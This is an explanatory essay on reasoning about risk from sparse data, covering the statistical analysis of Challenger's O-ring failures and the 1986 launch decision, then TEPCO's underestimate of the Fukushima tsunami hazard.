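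The official qualification range had a similar weakness. Several people at NASA and Thiokol understood that the motor was qualified from 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, took the lower limit to mean the average temperature of the fuel, which he put at 55°F that night. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, thought this absurd. He argued that so much fuel insulates itself, and that a booster could stand for hours in air at 100 below zero while the average fell by only a few degrees. A limit on that average therefore did not protect the thin seals near the outside of the casing. McDonald also doubted that every part of the motor had been tested at 40°F.

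In 1985, Thiokol bench-tested the rubber itself. Engineers squeezed a ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as the joint would open. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

Most joints sealed at around 75°F because gas pressure on a real booster helps push the ring into place. The bench tests did not include this pressure, so their results implied that even warm launches were unsafe, since 2.4 seconds is four times as long as the joint takes to open. The tests therefore could not establish the temperature at which a joint would fail, but they did show that cold made the seal more dependent on gas arriving in time.

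Only two tests reached the launch temperature, both of them cold-gas tests at 30°F. Engineers put a full-size ring in a full-size groove and raised the pressure from zero to 900 pounds per square inch in 600 milliseconds. Mulloy told the Commission that the results indicated a ring would seal at 30°F before the joint moved, but acknowledged that the apparatus was not an actual joint. The coldest test he knew of with both the ring and the putty was the static firing at 40°F.

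Tests after the accident showed that sealing in the cold depended on the size of the joint's initial gap. Engineers built small fixtures that reproduced both the pressure and the opening of the gap. With an initial gap of 0.020 inches, rings usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, probably the size in the failed joint, they did not seal at 25°F, were unreliable at 40 and 50°F, and sealed consistently without blow-by only at 55°F and above. The Commission warned that such fixtures did not fully reproduce a booster, whose gap varies around its circumference. Still, the results showed that a loosely fitting joint could pass a cold test that a tighter one would fail.

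### The teleconference of 27 January

NASA postponed the launch planned for 27 January because of high winds. That afternoon, Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, heard the forecast for the next morning and called a meeting of engineers. He later told the Commission that they objected because the launch would be "way below our data base" and "way below what we qualified for". He meant that it would be outside both the experience of earlier flights and the range he believed the company had approved.

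The forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F. At 8:45 p.m., about 30 people at Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center joined a teleconference. Thiokol's engineers presented charts on earlier seal damage, static firings and small-scale tests. Boisjoly explained that cold would reduce the squeeze on the rings, harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, all of which would make the primary ring slower to seal the joint.

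Boisjoly worried that a cold primary ring might fail too late for the secondary ring to take over. Thiokol had estimated the previous summer that the secondary would seal if it had to take over within 170 milliseconds of ignition. It was less likely to seal between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and had little chance after that. When the others asked Boisjoly to quantify this danger, he said he could not, although he knew that the temperature was moving "away from goodness".

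Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature of any earlier flight. Someone on the line pointed out that mission 61-A had suffered blow-by in October 1985, when its joints were at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the blow-by on 51-C had been much worse. The soot on 51-C's two damaged joints was as black as coal and covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees, while the soot on 61-A was paler and there was less of it.

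Mulloy argued that NASA had been flying since 1982 accepting that a joint might have only one dependable seal, and that Thiokol's data did not change the case for flying. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, at first stood by his engineers, then asked for five minutes to confer in private.

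The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers then agreed that the primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would be in position if the primary failed. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that the effects of temperature were a concern but the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. The manager in charge of shuttle projects at Marshall asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

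McDonald, who was with the NASA managers in Florida, kept arguing for a delay. He could understand why they questioned a limit of 53°F, but not why they would accept a launch below 40°F. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle managers never heard about Thiokol's objections. The launch director later said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known.

### Flights with damage and flights without

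The evidence had a second fault besides the lack of cold flights. When people discussed temperature, they compared the flights that had damaged field joints and left out the flights that had none.

The Commission drew two plots to show the effect. The first shows only the seven flights with seal damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. They are scattered across the range, and nothing in the plot suggests that cold was to blame. The second adds the flights without damage, all of which took place at 66°F or above.

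| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Damaged field joints | No recorded damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Above 65°F | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The damaged flights were split almost evenly between cold and warm, but there were five times as many warm flights overall, so the rate of damage was 100% below 65°F and 15% above it. Calculating these rates requires counting the undamaged flights too. The Commission concluded that some damage was almost certain below 65°F, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis that would have revealed this.

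The boosters from one of the warm flights sank before anyone could inspect them, so the warm rate is strictly 3 in 19. The counts also cover only the field joints, which differ in design from the other joints and were the ones in question that night. The Commission's list shows damage to a field, nozzle or igniter joint on ten of the warm flights. Counting all these joints makes the contrast much weaker, so an engineer who thought of seal damage as a single problem could reasonably have believed that it happened in any weather.

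The leak check also complicates the comparison. In February 1984 NASA raised the test pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which blew more holes in the putty, and all four cold flights came after this change. Among the fifteen flights with the higher pressure, damage was still more common in the cold, though the numbers are small. The list shows damaged field joints on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones.

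NASA and Thiokol could have corrected the selection of flights with records they already had. People still dispute how much a complete chart would have changed the decision. Even the full record includes no flights below 53°F, which is more than 20 degrees above the temperature on the day of the Challenger launch. It shows that damage became more common in the cold, but not the point at which a damaged seal lets gas through.

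### How damage came to count as margin

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it removed 0.053 inches of rubber from a primary ring, the worst erosion found on any recovered field joint before Challenger's last flight. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight based on this margin of about 5%. Later tests showed that a ring could still seal with 0.125 inches missing, nearly two and a half times the 1981 erosion.

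This reasoning had a gap, because the calculated maximum erosion applied only to rings that sealed. In 1985, the primary ring in a nozzle joint on mission 51-B never sealed. It lost 0.171 inches, and the gas went on to erode the secondary ring. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. Marshall attributed the failure to a leak check run at too low a pressure to reveal a faulty ring, and raised the pressure for later nozzles. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the shuttle was safe to fly while they worked on the seals.

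Every flight that returned safely strengthened the belief that the seals could tolerate damage, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the normalisation of deviance. Yet the same flights had repeatedly contradicted the original expectation that the rings would stay undamaged, and they counted as passes only because NASA had changed the standard after seeing the results.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman rejected the idea that such a record could show a margin. Officials had spoken of a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beams are designed to carry three times the expected load, to allow for extra weight or weak material. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through,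 the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The beams were not meant to crack, so the crack shows that something is happening that the designers do not understand.

The objection depends on the causes of erosion being poorly understood. If engineers know what controls erosion and how deep it can go, they can treat the remaining rubber as a margin. Feynman argued that they did not know this. Erosion varied between flights and between joints for reasons nobody could explain, so the next case could be worse than any seen so far. The formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to data on a similar material, and some of the data points were twice the predicted value. The strength of the gas jet depended on unpredictable holes in the putty. Blow-by also showed that a ring could fail without eroding through.

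Feynman compared relying on past flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort before the next. Even without the change in temperature, 24 safe flights were compatible with a failure rate of up to 12%. Feynman reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Twenty-four safe flights were too few to distinguish between those estimates.

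### The managers' case

The managers were right that the data were inconclusive. McDonald, who opposed the launch, told the Commission that the second-worst blow-by in a field joint had occurred at about the highest launch temperature. Three static firings below 50°F had left the field joints undamaged, and the O-rings had sealed in both tests at 30°F. Boisjoly had no calculation showing that the joint would fail. Thiokol had called the condition acceptable after the coldest flight.

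They also had reason to question 53°F as a limit. It was the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had happened to fly, and that flight had the worst blow-by in a field joint, so it was hardly a proven safe limit. NASA's formal launch conditions set no minimum temperature for the joints. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. He said that with a limit of 53°F, the shuttle might have to wait until April.

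But inconclusive data cannot rule out a hazard. Mulloy told the Commission that he did not believe NASA had considered temperature when it accepted the joint without a dependable backup in 1982, so the lack of a temperature limit did not mean that engineers had found one unnecessary. The 24 launches under the existing rules did not show that those rules were adequate at 30°F, because no shuttle had flown at that temperature. Thiokol's limit may have been arbitrary, but it was the coldest temperature in the flight record. To launch below it, NASA needed a separate reason to believe that the joint would still seal.

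On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail in the cold. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to satisfy Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that he realised only several days later that the roles had been reversed that evening. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have supplied such proof. All six field joints were cold at launch, but only one failed.

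## Could the shuttle data have shown the danger?

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley estimated the risk of launching Challenger with its joints at 31°F, using only data available before the launch. Others have since reanalysed the same flights. The estimates of risk agree far more closely for temperatures at which shuttles had flown than for 31°F.

### A curve through 23 flights

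Each of the 23 earlier flights with recovered boosters had six primary field-joint O-rings, for a total of 138. Hot gas had eroded or leaked past nine of them.

A straight line is a poor way to relate damage to temperature. As *Examples and applications*, a textbook chapter that uses these flights, points out, a line extended far enough gives probabilities below zero or above one. Logistic regression avoids this by working with odds, the chance that a ring is damaged divided by the chance that it is not. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value. If *p* is the chance of damage to a ring and *t* is the joint temperature in °F, the equation that Dalal and his co-authors fitted is:

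log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

These two numbers make the observed pattern of damaged and undamaged rings most probable. The minus sign means that damage becomes less likely as the joint gets warmer, and each extra degree cuts the odds by about 11%. At 31°F the right-hand side is 1.501, so the odds of damage are e^1.501, or about 4.5 to 1. The chance of damage is therefore 4.5/5.5, or 82%.

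| Joint temperature | Chance of damage per ring, all 23 flights | Expected number damaged out of six | Chance per ring, seven damaged flights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70°F | 4.7% | 0.3 | 22% |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 | 21% |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 | 21% |

The last column comes from fitting the same equation to only the seven flights with damaged field joints. The effect of temperature disappears, and the estimate for warm launches is far too high because every remaining flight has at least one damaged ring out of six. The missing temperature effect depends heavily on mission 61-A, which had two damaged rings at 75°F. In *Challenger*, a teaching note for statistics students, Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the trend even in the incomplete plot if only one ring had been damaged on that flight.

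Accounts differ on whether anyone used the incomplete plot that night. Dalal and his co-authors wrote that it played an important part in the teleconference. Simonoff (1999) wrote in *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* that two Thiokol employees produced the data later to illustrate the reasoning, and that the charts sent to NASA were even less informative.

The full data leave the strength of the temperature effect uncertain. Simonoff gives a 95% confidence interval in which each extra degree cuts the odds of damage by 2% to 19%. That range matters little for a difference of one or two degrees, but Challenger's joints were 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. If the chance of damage is 26% at 53°F, it rises to 37% at 31°F under the weakest effect in the interval and to 97% under the strongest.

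### From a damaged seal to a lost shuttle

The chance of disaster was lower than the 82% chance of damage to each ring, because a joint failed only if gas got past the primary ring and then the secondary one. Seven shuttles had returned safely with damaged field joints. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, and at 2% or more at 60°F. The distribution they calculated to express their uncertainty had a mean of at least 16% and a median of at least 13% at 31°F, and a mean of 0.4% and a median of 2% at 60°F.

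After the accident, a committee reviewing NASA's risk methods worked through a similar calculation. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* presents it purely as an illustration, but it shows where the evidence was thin:

1. The primary ring erodes. The estimate at 31°F is 95%, with a 90% interval from 50% to 100%.
2. Gas gets past the eroded primary ring. This had happened in 7 of 24 cases, or 29%.
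3. The gas erodes the secondary ring. This had happened in 2 of 7 cases, also 29%.
4. The eroded secondary ring fails. No secondary ring had failed in flight, so the committee left this probability, *x*, open.
5. The shuttle is lost. The committee treated this as certain once both rings had failed.

Multiplying the first three figures gives 7.9% for each joint. If *x* is the chance that an eroded secondary ring fails, the chance that at least one of the six joints fails is 1 − (1 − 0.079*x*)^6. This ranges from zero if an eroded secondary ring always holds to 39% if it always fails. For *x* = 25%, the committee gave a 90% interval from 1.0% to 11.8%.

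Only the first step in this calculation depends on temperature. The analysts found no statistically significant temperature effect in the second and third steps, but with so few cases they could easily have missed one. Thiokol's engineers had physical reasons to expect the secondary ring to respond more slowly in the cold as well. If they were right, the calculation understates the danger at 31°F.

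The estimate for 60°F is more reliable, because shuttles had flown both above and below that temperature. The estimated chance of disaster there was still 2%, or one launch in 50, whereas NASA's managers had told Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100,000. The flight record therefore gave reason to doubt the safety of mild-weather launches too.

### Curves that agree until the data run out

In 1991 the statistician Michael Lavine objected that the estimate at 31°F depended on the choice of a logistic curve. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes and develops this objection. The logistic curve is one of several S-shaped curves that statisticians use to relate a probability to a measurement. More than one of them fits the shuttle data well, and the data include no flight below 53°F, so they can't be used to tell which curve is right at colder temperatures.

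Lavine then analyzed the data without fitting a curve, assuming only that rings erode independently and that erosion never becomes less likely as the temperature falls. On the coldest flight, at 53°F, two of the six primary rings had eroded, so the best estimate of the probability of erosion at that temperature is one third. Under these assumptions, any probability from one third to one at 31°F fits the record equally well. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because it comes from six rings on a single flight.

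Draper gave six models of ring erosion equal weight at first, then adjusted the weights according to how well each model explained the flight data.

| Model | Average estimate of erosion per ring at 31°F | Weight after comparison with the flights |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 97% | 28% |
| Logistic curve | 90% | 29% |
| Logistic curve, with leak-check pressure added | 88% | 6% |
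| Probit curve | 85% | 30% |
| Logistic curve, with temperature squared added | 54% | 6% |
| No effect of temperature | 5% | 0.5% |

Apart from the model with no temperature effect, the curves almost coincide at the temperatures in which shuttles had flown, but at 31°F their estimates range from 54% to 97%. Combining all six models gives a 90% interval from 33% to 100%, compared with 50% to 100% in the original analysis. Draper calculates that the combined estimate is about as informative as testing one ring at 31°F would have been.

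The answer also depends on what analysts count as damage. *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares two versions of the flight data that appear in textbooks. The version that matches the original paper gives an 82% chance of damage at 31°F, while the other, which seems to define damage slightly differently, gives 99%.

The estimates for erosion and for damage of any kind contradict each other. At 31°F, a logistic curve gives a 90 to 95% chance of erosion but only an 82% chance of any damage, although every eroded ring is a damaged ring. The contradiction comes from two rings on flight 61-A, which launched at 75°F. Gas had blown past them without eroding them, and counting them as damaged at that warm temperature flattens the curve. When Simonoff removed that flight, the estimate for any damage rose from 82% to 96%.

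Lavine later recommended in *Frequentist, Bayes, or Other?* (2019) that analysts look for many models that describe the data well, and trust the conclusions on which those models agree more than those on which they differ. For the shuttle, every model that included a temperature effect gave a much higher probability of erosion at 31°F than at 70°F, though the models differed on how much higher.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, reject both the logistic curve and Lavine's alternative for predicting so far outside the data. They propose adding engineering judgement explicitly. A group of experts follows a set procedure to agree how likely damage is before considering the temperature, and expert judgement also extends the model's inputs below 53°F. The model then produces several estimates for 31°F, one for each assumed strength of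 the temperature effect. The decision-maker can choose one of these or use a lower bound.

This approach makes it easier to see which part of an estimate comes from flights and which from opinion. Lavine's assumption that cold never makes erosion less likely was also a judgement, based on the behaviour of rubber. But the Bayesian method does not show whether the experts are right. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers and managers disagreed about the judgement that the model would have needed.

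### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in the 1997 book *Visual Explanations* that the engineers had the right theory but presented it badly. Their 13 charts gave temperatures for only two of the earlier flights, and none plotted seal damage against temperature. Tufte drew that graph, plotting a score for the severity of damage on each earlier flight against its temperature. The scores rise steeply as the temperature falls, and the temperature forecast for Challenger is far below that of any earlier flight. Tufte wrote that if the engineers had shown such a graph, nobody would have dared to launch.

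The philosopher Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two others replied in 2002 that the engineers could not have drawn the graph because they knew the ring temperatures for only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received nothing. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. When 51-C took off, the air was at 64°F, but its rings were still at 53°F after several cold days on the pad, so an engineer would have needed the recent weather history for each flight. *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis*, a teaching case by Wujek (1995), also reports that the full table was not available before the accident, but its source is again Boisjoly, who had a personal stake in the dispute.

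Robison, Boisjoly and their co-authors also accused Tufte of mixing air temperatures with ring temperatures. This criticism is doubtful, because the Commission's table, which the National Academies reprint, gives a joint temperature for every recovered flight. The figures are easy to confuse because later authors label them differently. Simonoff, for example, calls them ambient temperatures.

Robison and the others also objected that Tufte had plotted the wrong measure. His score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, but the engineers mainly feared that a cold ring would not seal, so the important comparison was between the blow-by on 51-C and on 61-A. They admitted that two flights are weak evidence of a trend, but thought them enough for engineers whose rule was to avoid unusual risks.

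The reply shows that the engineers could not have hidden or overlooked the table, because they did not have it. NASA and Thiokol can still be faulted as organisations, because between them they could have worked out the temperatures at any time in the year after 51-C. A complete graph might also have weakened the managers' best argument, that 61-A had suffered blow-by in warm weather, by showing that 61-A was an exception among the 23 flights. If damage to each ring is assumed to be independent, the fitted curve gives only about a 1% chance of two or more damaged rings on a flight at 75°F.

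Tufte's certainty that the graph would have stopped the launch is harder to accept. The managers already knew that the launch would be far colder than any before it, and they went ahead. The graph would have shown them a clear trend down to 53°F, but a manager who wanted proof of failure at 31°F could still have called it inconclusive.

### Who should have to prove what

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. Their answer, which Cherry reprints, was that it could only have been a probability. Nobody could have estimated it with any precision from the flights without knowing which curve is correct at temperatures below 53°F.

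It takes much less evidence to rebut the claim that the launch was safe. Anyone who makes that claim has to rule out the curves on which the risk is high, and the flight record could not rule them out. It favoured them, since the only model in Draper's comparison with a low estimate at 31°F fitted worst. Allowing for uncertainty about the curve widened the range of possible risks, but nearly all of that range was above what anyone would accept, so the case against launching became stronger.

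The decision did not require a precise figure either. By the 1989 estimates, waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the chance of disaster from 13% to 2%, so waiting was worthwhile if the delay was less than 11% as bad as losing the crew and shuttle. Even if waiting would have cut the chance by only one percentage point, it was worthwhile if the delay was less than 1% as bad as that loss.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on people who want to go outside the tested range when there is evidence that the change matters. Without that condition, the rule could forbid almost anything, because every launch differs from earlier ones in some way and one can always draw a curve that rises sharply just beyond the last data point. A shuttle launched at 82°F would also have been outside the range of experience, by one degree, but nothing suggested that a little more warmth would harm the seals,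 and in bench tests the rubber had recovered better when warm. For cold, there was a known mechanism and a trend within the flight record, and the launch would be much colder than any before it.

People who took part in the teleconference disagree about whether NASA reversed that burden. Lund came to think it had, but Brian Russell, also of Thiokol, remembered the discussion as much like an ordinary flight readiness review. Robison, Boisjoly and their co-authors say that the engineers would have preferred to stop all flights until someone had found and fixed the fault. NASA had already decided to keep flying during the redesign, so the night before the launch the engineers asked only that it not launch at temperatures colder than those of earlier flights. To justify going colder, NASA could have fired a full-size booster at 31°F, with its joints assembled and its putty left as for a flight.

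## Fukushima: a historical record too short for the tsunami

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami that flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Three of its six reactors melted down within three days. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had twice raised its estimate of the largest tsunami the plant might face, eventually to 6.1 m, but the water reached 15.5 m.

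TEPCO relied mainly on the record of past tsunamis because nobody can stage one as a test, whereas NASA could have test-fired a cold booster.

### From 3.1 metres to 6.1

Engineers measured heights at the plant from a reference level at Onahama, a port about 50 km to the south. This level is about 0.7 m below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. In May 1960, a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest ever recorded, sent a tsunami across the Pacific, and the water at Onahama rose to 3.122 m. TEPCO took that reading as the design level for its first reactor, which the government approved in 1966. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, 3.122 m was still the design level in the plant's licence in March 2011.

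The ground at the site was originally 30 to 35 m high. TEPCO dug away more than 20 m of soil and rock, and put the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 m and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 m. The seawater pumps that removed the reactors' heat stood at 4 m. Building low gave the reactors firm foundations and made it cheaper to pump cooling water. It also seemed safe, because the main buildings were nearly 7 m above the design level.

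In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline of the company's decisions, reports that this method gave 5.4 to 5.7 m for Fukushima Daiichi. In 2009 TEPCO repeated the calculation with newer data on the seabed and tides, and the upper figure rose to 6.1 m. Both times TEPCO raised seawater pumps or their motors. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), had not asked for either calculation and did not formally review them.

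| Year | Basis of the estimate | Level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Tide reading from the Chilean tsunami | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method | 5.4 to 5.7 |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5 |
| 2008 | Trial: great earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4 to 10.2 in front of the reactors, up to 15.7 on the site |
| 2008 | Trial: repeat of the tsunami of 869 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
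| 2009 | Civil engineers' method, newer data | 5.4 to 6.1 |
| 2011 | The tsunami itself | 13.1 at the plant, up to 15.5 on the site |

TEPCO did not adopt the two trial results of 2008 as design levels.

### How the 2002 method chose its earthquakes

The civil engineers' method simulates tsunamis on a computer:

1. Engineers start from a standard list of earthquake sources around Japan, modelled on earthquakes in the historical record.
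2. They vary the position, depth and angle of each fault to allow for uncertainty.
3. They calculate the waves that each version would send to the site, and take the most extreme as the design tsunami.
4. They check that it exceeds every recorded and calculated historical tsunami at the site.

TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi. The highest water came from a simulation of a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima, whose magnitude the engineers raised from 7.9 to 8.

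The many simulations covered only variations on the listed sources, none of which lay in the part of the Japan Trench facing the plant. The trench is where the Pacific plate begins to slide beneath Japan, and it is farther offshore than the source of the 1938 earthquake. Farther north, an earthquake near the trench in 1896 had produced a tsunami that reached 38 m on the coast. The record contained no such event off Fukushima, and the method assumed that none would occur there.

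If a stretch of trench has no recorded large earthquakes for a few centuries, the plates there may be slipping past each other smoothly, so that little strain builds up. Or they may be stuck and storing strain for a large earthquake, of a kind that recurs at intervals longer than the record. Distinguishing between the two requires evidence about the fault itself.

Older magnitude scales also understated the largest earthquakes. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the surface-wave scale starts to level off at around magnitude 8. The seismologist Hiroo Kanamori applied it to the 2011 earthquake and got 8.2. The modern scale uses the seismic moment, which combines the area of fault that slipped, how far it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. On that scale, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake has about 16 times the moment of an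 8.2. A catalogue based on older measurements could therefore greatly understate the power of a coast's largest earthquakes.

Other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s and 1970s, but according to the IAEA, assessors abroad commonly increased the largest recorded magnitude and assumed that the earthquake would happen at the closest possible point to the plant. They could also use evidence from similar faults elsewhere. The Chilean earthquake and a magnitude 9.2 earthquake in Alaska in 1964 had both struck the Pacific rim shortly before the plant received its first permit. TEPCO used the height of the Chilean tsunami after it crossed the Pacific, but Japanese assessors did not believe that an earthquake of that size could happen off their own coast.

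### What 400 quiet years can rule out

Japanese records of earthquake damage go back to 599, but the earliest earthquake TEPCO used to check the hazard around the site was in 1611. The usable record was therefore about 400 years long.

A Poisson model, which assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate, gives a rough idea of how much such a record can show. If events of at least a given size happen once every *T* years on average (their return period), the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/*T*).

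An event with a return period of 1,000 years has a 67% chance, e^(−0.4), of being absent from a 400-year record, and about a 4% chance, 1 − e^(−0.04), of occurring at least once during 40 years of operation. A planner who assumes the hazard doesn't exist because it is missing from the record would therefore be making a mistake that probably couldn't be detected from the record.

| Return period | Chance that a 400-year record contains no event | Chance of at least one event in 40 years |
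|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1.8% | 33% |
| 500 years | 45% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 years | 67% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 years | 96% | 0.4% |

The 95% bound used earlier for failure-free trials also applies to 400 years without an event. Setting e^(−400/*T*) equal to 0.05 gives a return period *T* of about 134 years. The record therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only events that happen more often than once in 134 years on average. An event with that return period would have a 26% chance of happening at least once in 40 years.

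The IAEA gives about 10,000 years as the usual return period for extreme natural events in nuclear design. A record with no such tsunami would have to cover about 30,000 years to establish, on its own, that one is that rare.

In 2006, TEPCO staff presented a much more reassuring estimate at an engineering conference. They used a probabilistic method that the civil engineers were still developing, and put the yearly chance of a tsunami higher than 10 m at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. TEPCO regarded this as a trial of the method, not as an estimate of the actual frequency at the plant. A 400-year record could not have shown that the chance was so low, so the result depended heavily on the model's assumptions about possible earthquakes.

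### Does the Poisson model fit a fault?

The model's most doubtful assumption is a constant rate. Plates keep moving between earthquakes, so a stuck fault may become more likely to slip as time passes. The geologist Koji Minoura and colleagues suggested in 2001 that very large tsunamis might strike Japan's east coast every 800 to 1,100 years. The last known such tsunami, the Jogan tsunami, was in 869, about 1,100 years before the plant began operating.

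A hypothetical example shows how much the time since the last great tsunami could matter. Suppose the intervals between great tsunamis follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 years and a standard deviation of 250. If none occurred between 869 and 1971, the chance of one in the following 40 years is about 17%, four times the Poisson figure. If the intervals were less regular, the elapsed time would matter less. But on a fault that ruptures in cycles, a long quiet period is normal before a great earthquake, so it is even less reassuring than the Poisson model implies.

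The 1,000-year return period applies to tsunamis roughly the size of Jogan. TEPCO's later calculation suggested that a repeat of Jogan would stop just short of the main buildings, so a flood deep enough to reach them may have been considerably rarer. The model also assumes that someone would have recorded such an event if it had happened, which is more plausible for the last 400 years than for earlier centuries.

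A 4% chance per site is also significant for an industry with many plants. If ten sites each faced an independent 1,000-year hazard, the chance that at least one would suffer it within 40 years would be 33%. Neighbouring sites are not independent, since one tsunami can strike several of them, but a regulator responsible for all the sites still faces a larger risk than the owner of one.

### Evidence from outside the record

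Tsunamis carry sand inland and leave it in layers that geologists can find and date. The plain around Sendai, north of the plant, preserves such a layer from the Jogan tsunami. A survey after the 2011 tsunami found that it had flooded an area of the plain comparable to the area Jogan flooded, and had left major deposits up to 4 km from the sea.

The deposits showed that a great tsunami had struck the region, but the earthquake's location was harder to establish. In 1990 researchers placed it well to the north, and in 2001 off Miyagi, the prefecture north of Fukushima. In 2008 Kenji Satake and colleagues proposed a source extending from Miyagi to Fukushima, but said that more surveys were needed to settle the question. TEPCO investigated five places along the coast near its plants between November 2009 and March 2010. It found tsunami sand at the two places north of Fukushima Daiichi but not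 at the three to the south, a result that did not fully agree with Satake's model.

A second warning came in July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method. A long-term assessment by the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake of magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench, including the quiet stretch off Fukushima.

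TEPCO tested this idea in 2008. The government's assessment did not include a detailed model of the earthquake, so the company's engineers moved the source of the 1896 tsunami south in their model, to the trench off Fukushima. They calculated water levels of 8.4 to 10.2 m in front of the reactors and up to 15.7 m at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 m. They were still using the civil engineers' method, and changing the source earthquake was enough to produce flooding at the plant in the calculations.

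The calculated 15.7 m is close to the 15.5 m of 2011, but the match is partly luck. In front of Units 1 to 4, the calculation gave at most 9.3 m, well below the 13.1 m of the real tsunami. The 2011 earthquake broke a much larger area of fault than the modelled earthquake. It sent out several sets of waves, some of which reached Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced each other. At Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant 12 km to the south, the peaks did not coincide and the tsunami was only 9.1 m high. The trial calculation correctly identified a danger to the main buildings, but it did not predict the 2011 earthquake.

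In December 2008 TEPCO also used Satake's model to calculate how high the water would reach in a repeat of the Jogan tsunami. The result was 8.7 to 9.2 m, high enough to swamp the seawater pumps but not to flood the ground around the main buildings.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a geologist at a government-affiliated research institute, challenged TEPCO's interim earthquake report at a government committee hearing and warned that the evidence from Jogan pointed to a risk of large tsunamis. NISA, the regulator, called for an appropriate response in July as the research on Jogan progressed, according to TEPCO. On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, the company explained its tsunami calculations to NISA.

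### Why TEPCO treated the results as provisional

TEPCO gave several reasons for not protecting the plant against the higher levels straight away:

- The record contained no earthquake of around magnitude 8 in the trench off Fukushima.
- The civil engineers' method was the accepted standard, and other power companies used it.
- The civil engineers, the government's Central Disaster Management Council and the two prefectures had not included such a source in their own work.
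- Japanese seismologists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible in the trench.
- The source of the Jogan tsunami was still uncertain, and more surveys were needed.

TEPCO therefore asked the civil engineers to review which sources their method should include. TEPCO staff later told the National Research Council that they expected the review to last from 2009 to 2012 and a new method to appear in 2013. NISA did not expect the tsunami part of the plant's safety review until 2016.

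The first three reasons were less independent than they seem. The civil engineers had built their list of tsunami sources from the historical record. The Central Disaster Management Council had considered the government's long-term assessment but left out the earthquake off Fukushima, because it was unclear whether planners could assume an earthquake where none had occurred before. Both bodies were relying on the same 400 years without a recorded earthquake there, so their agreement added little evidence.

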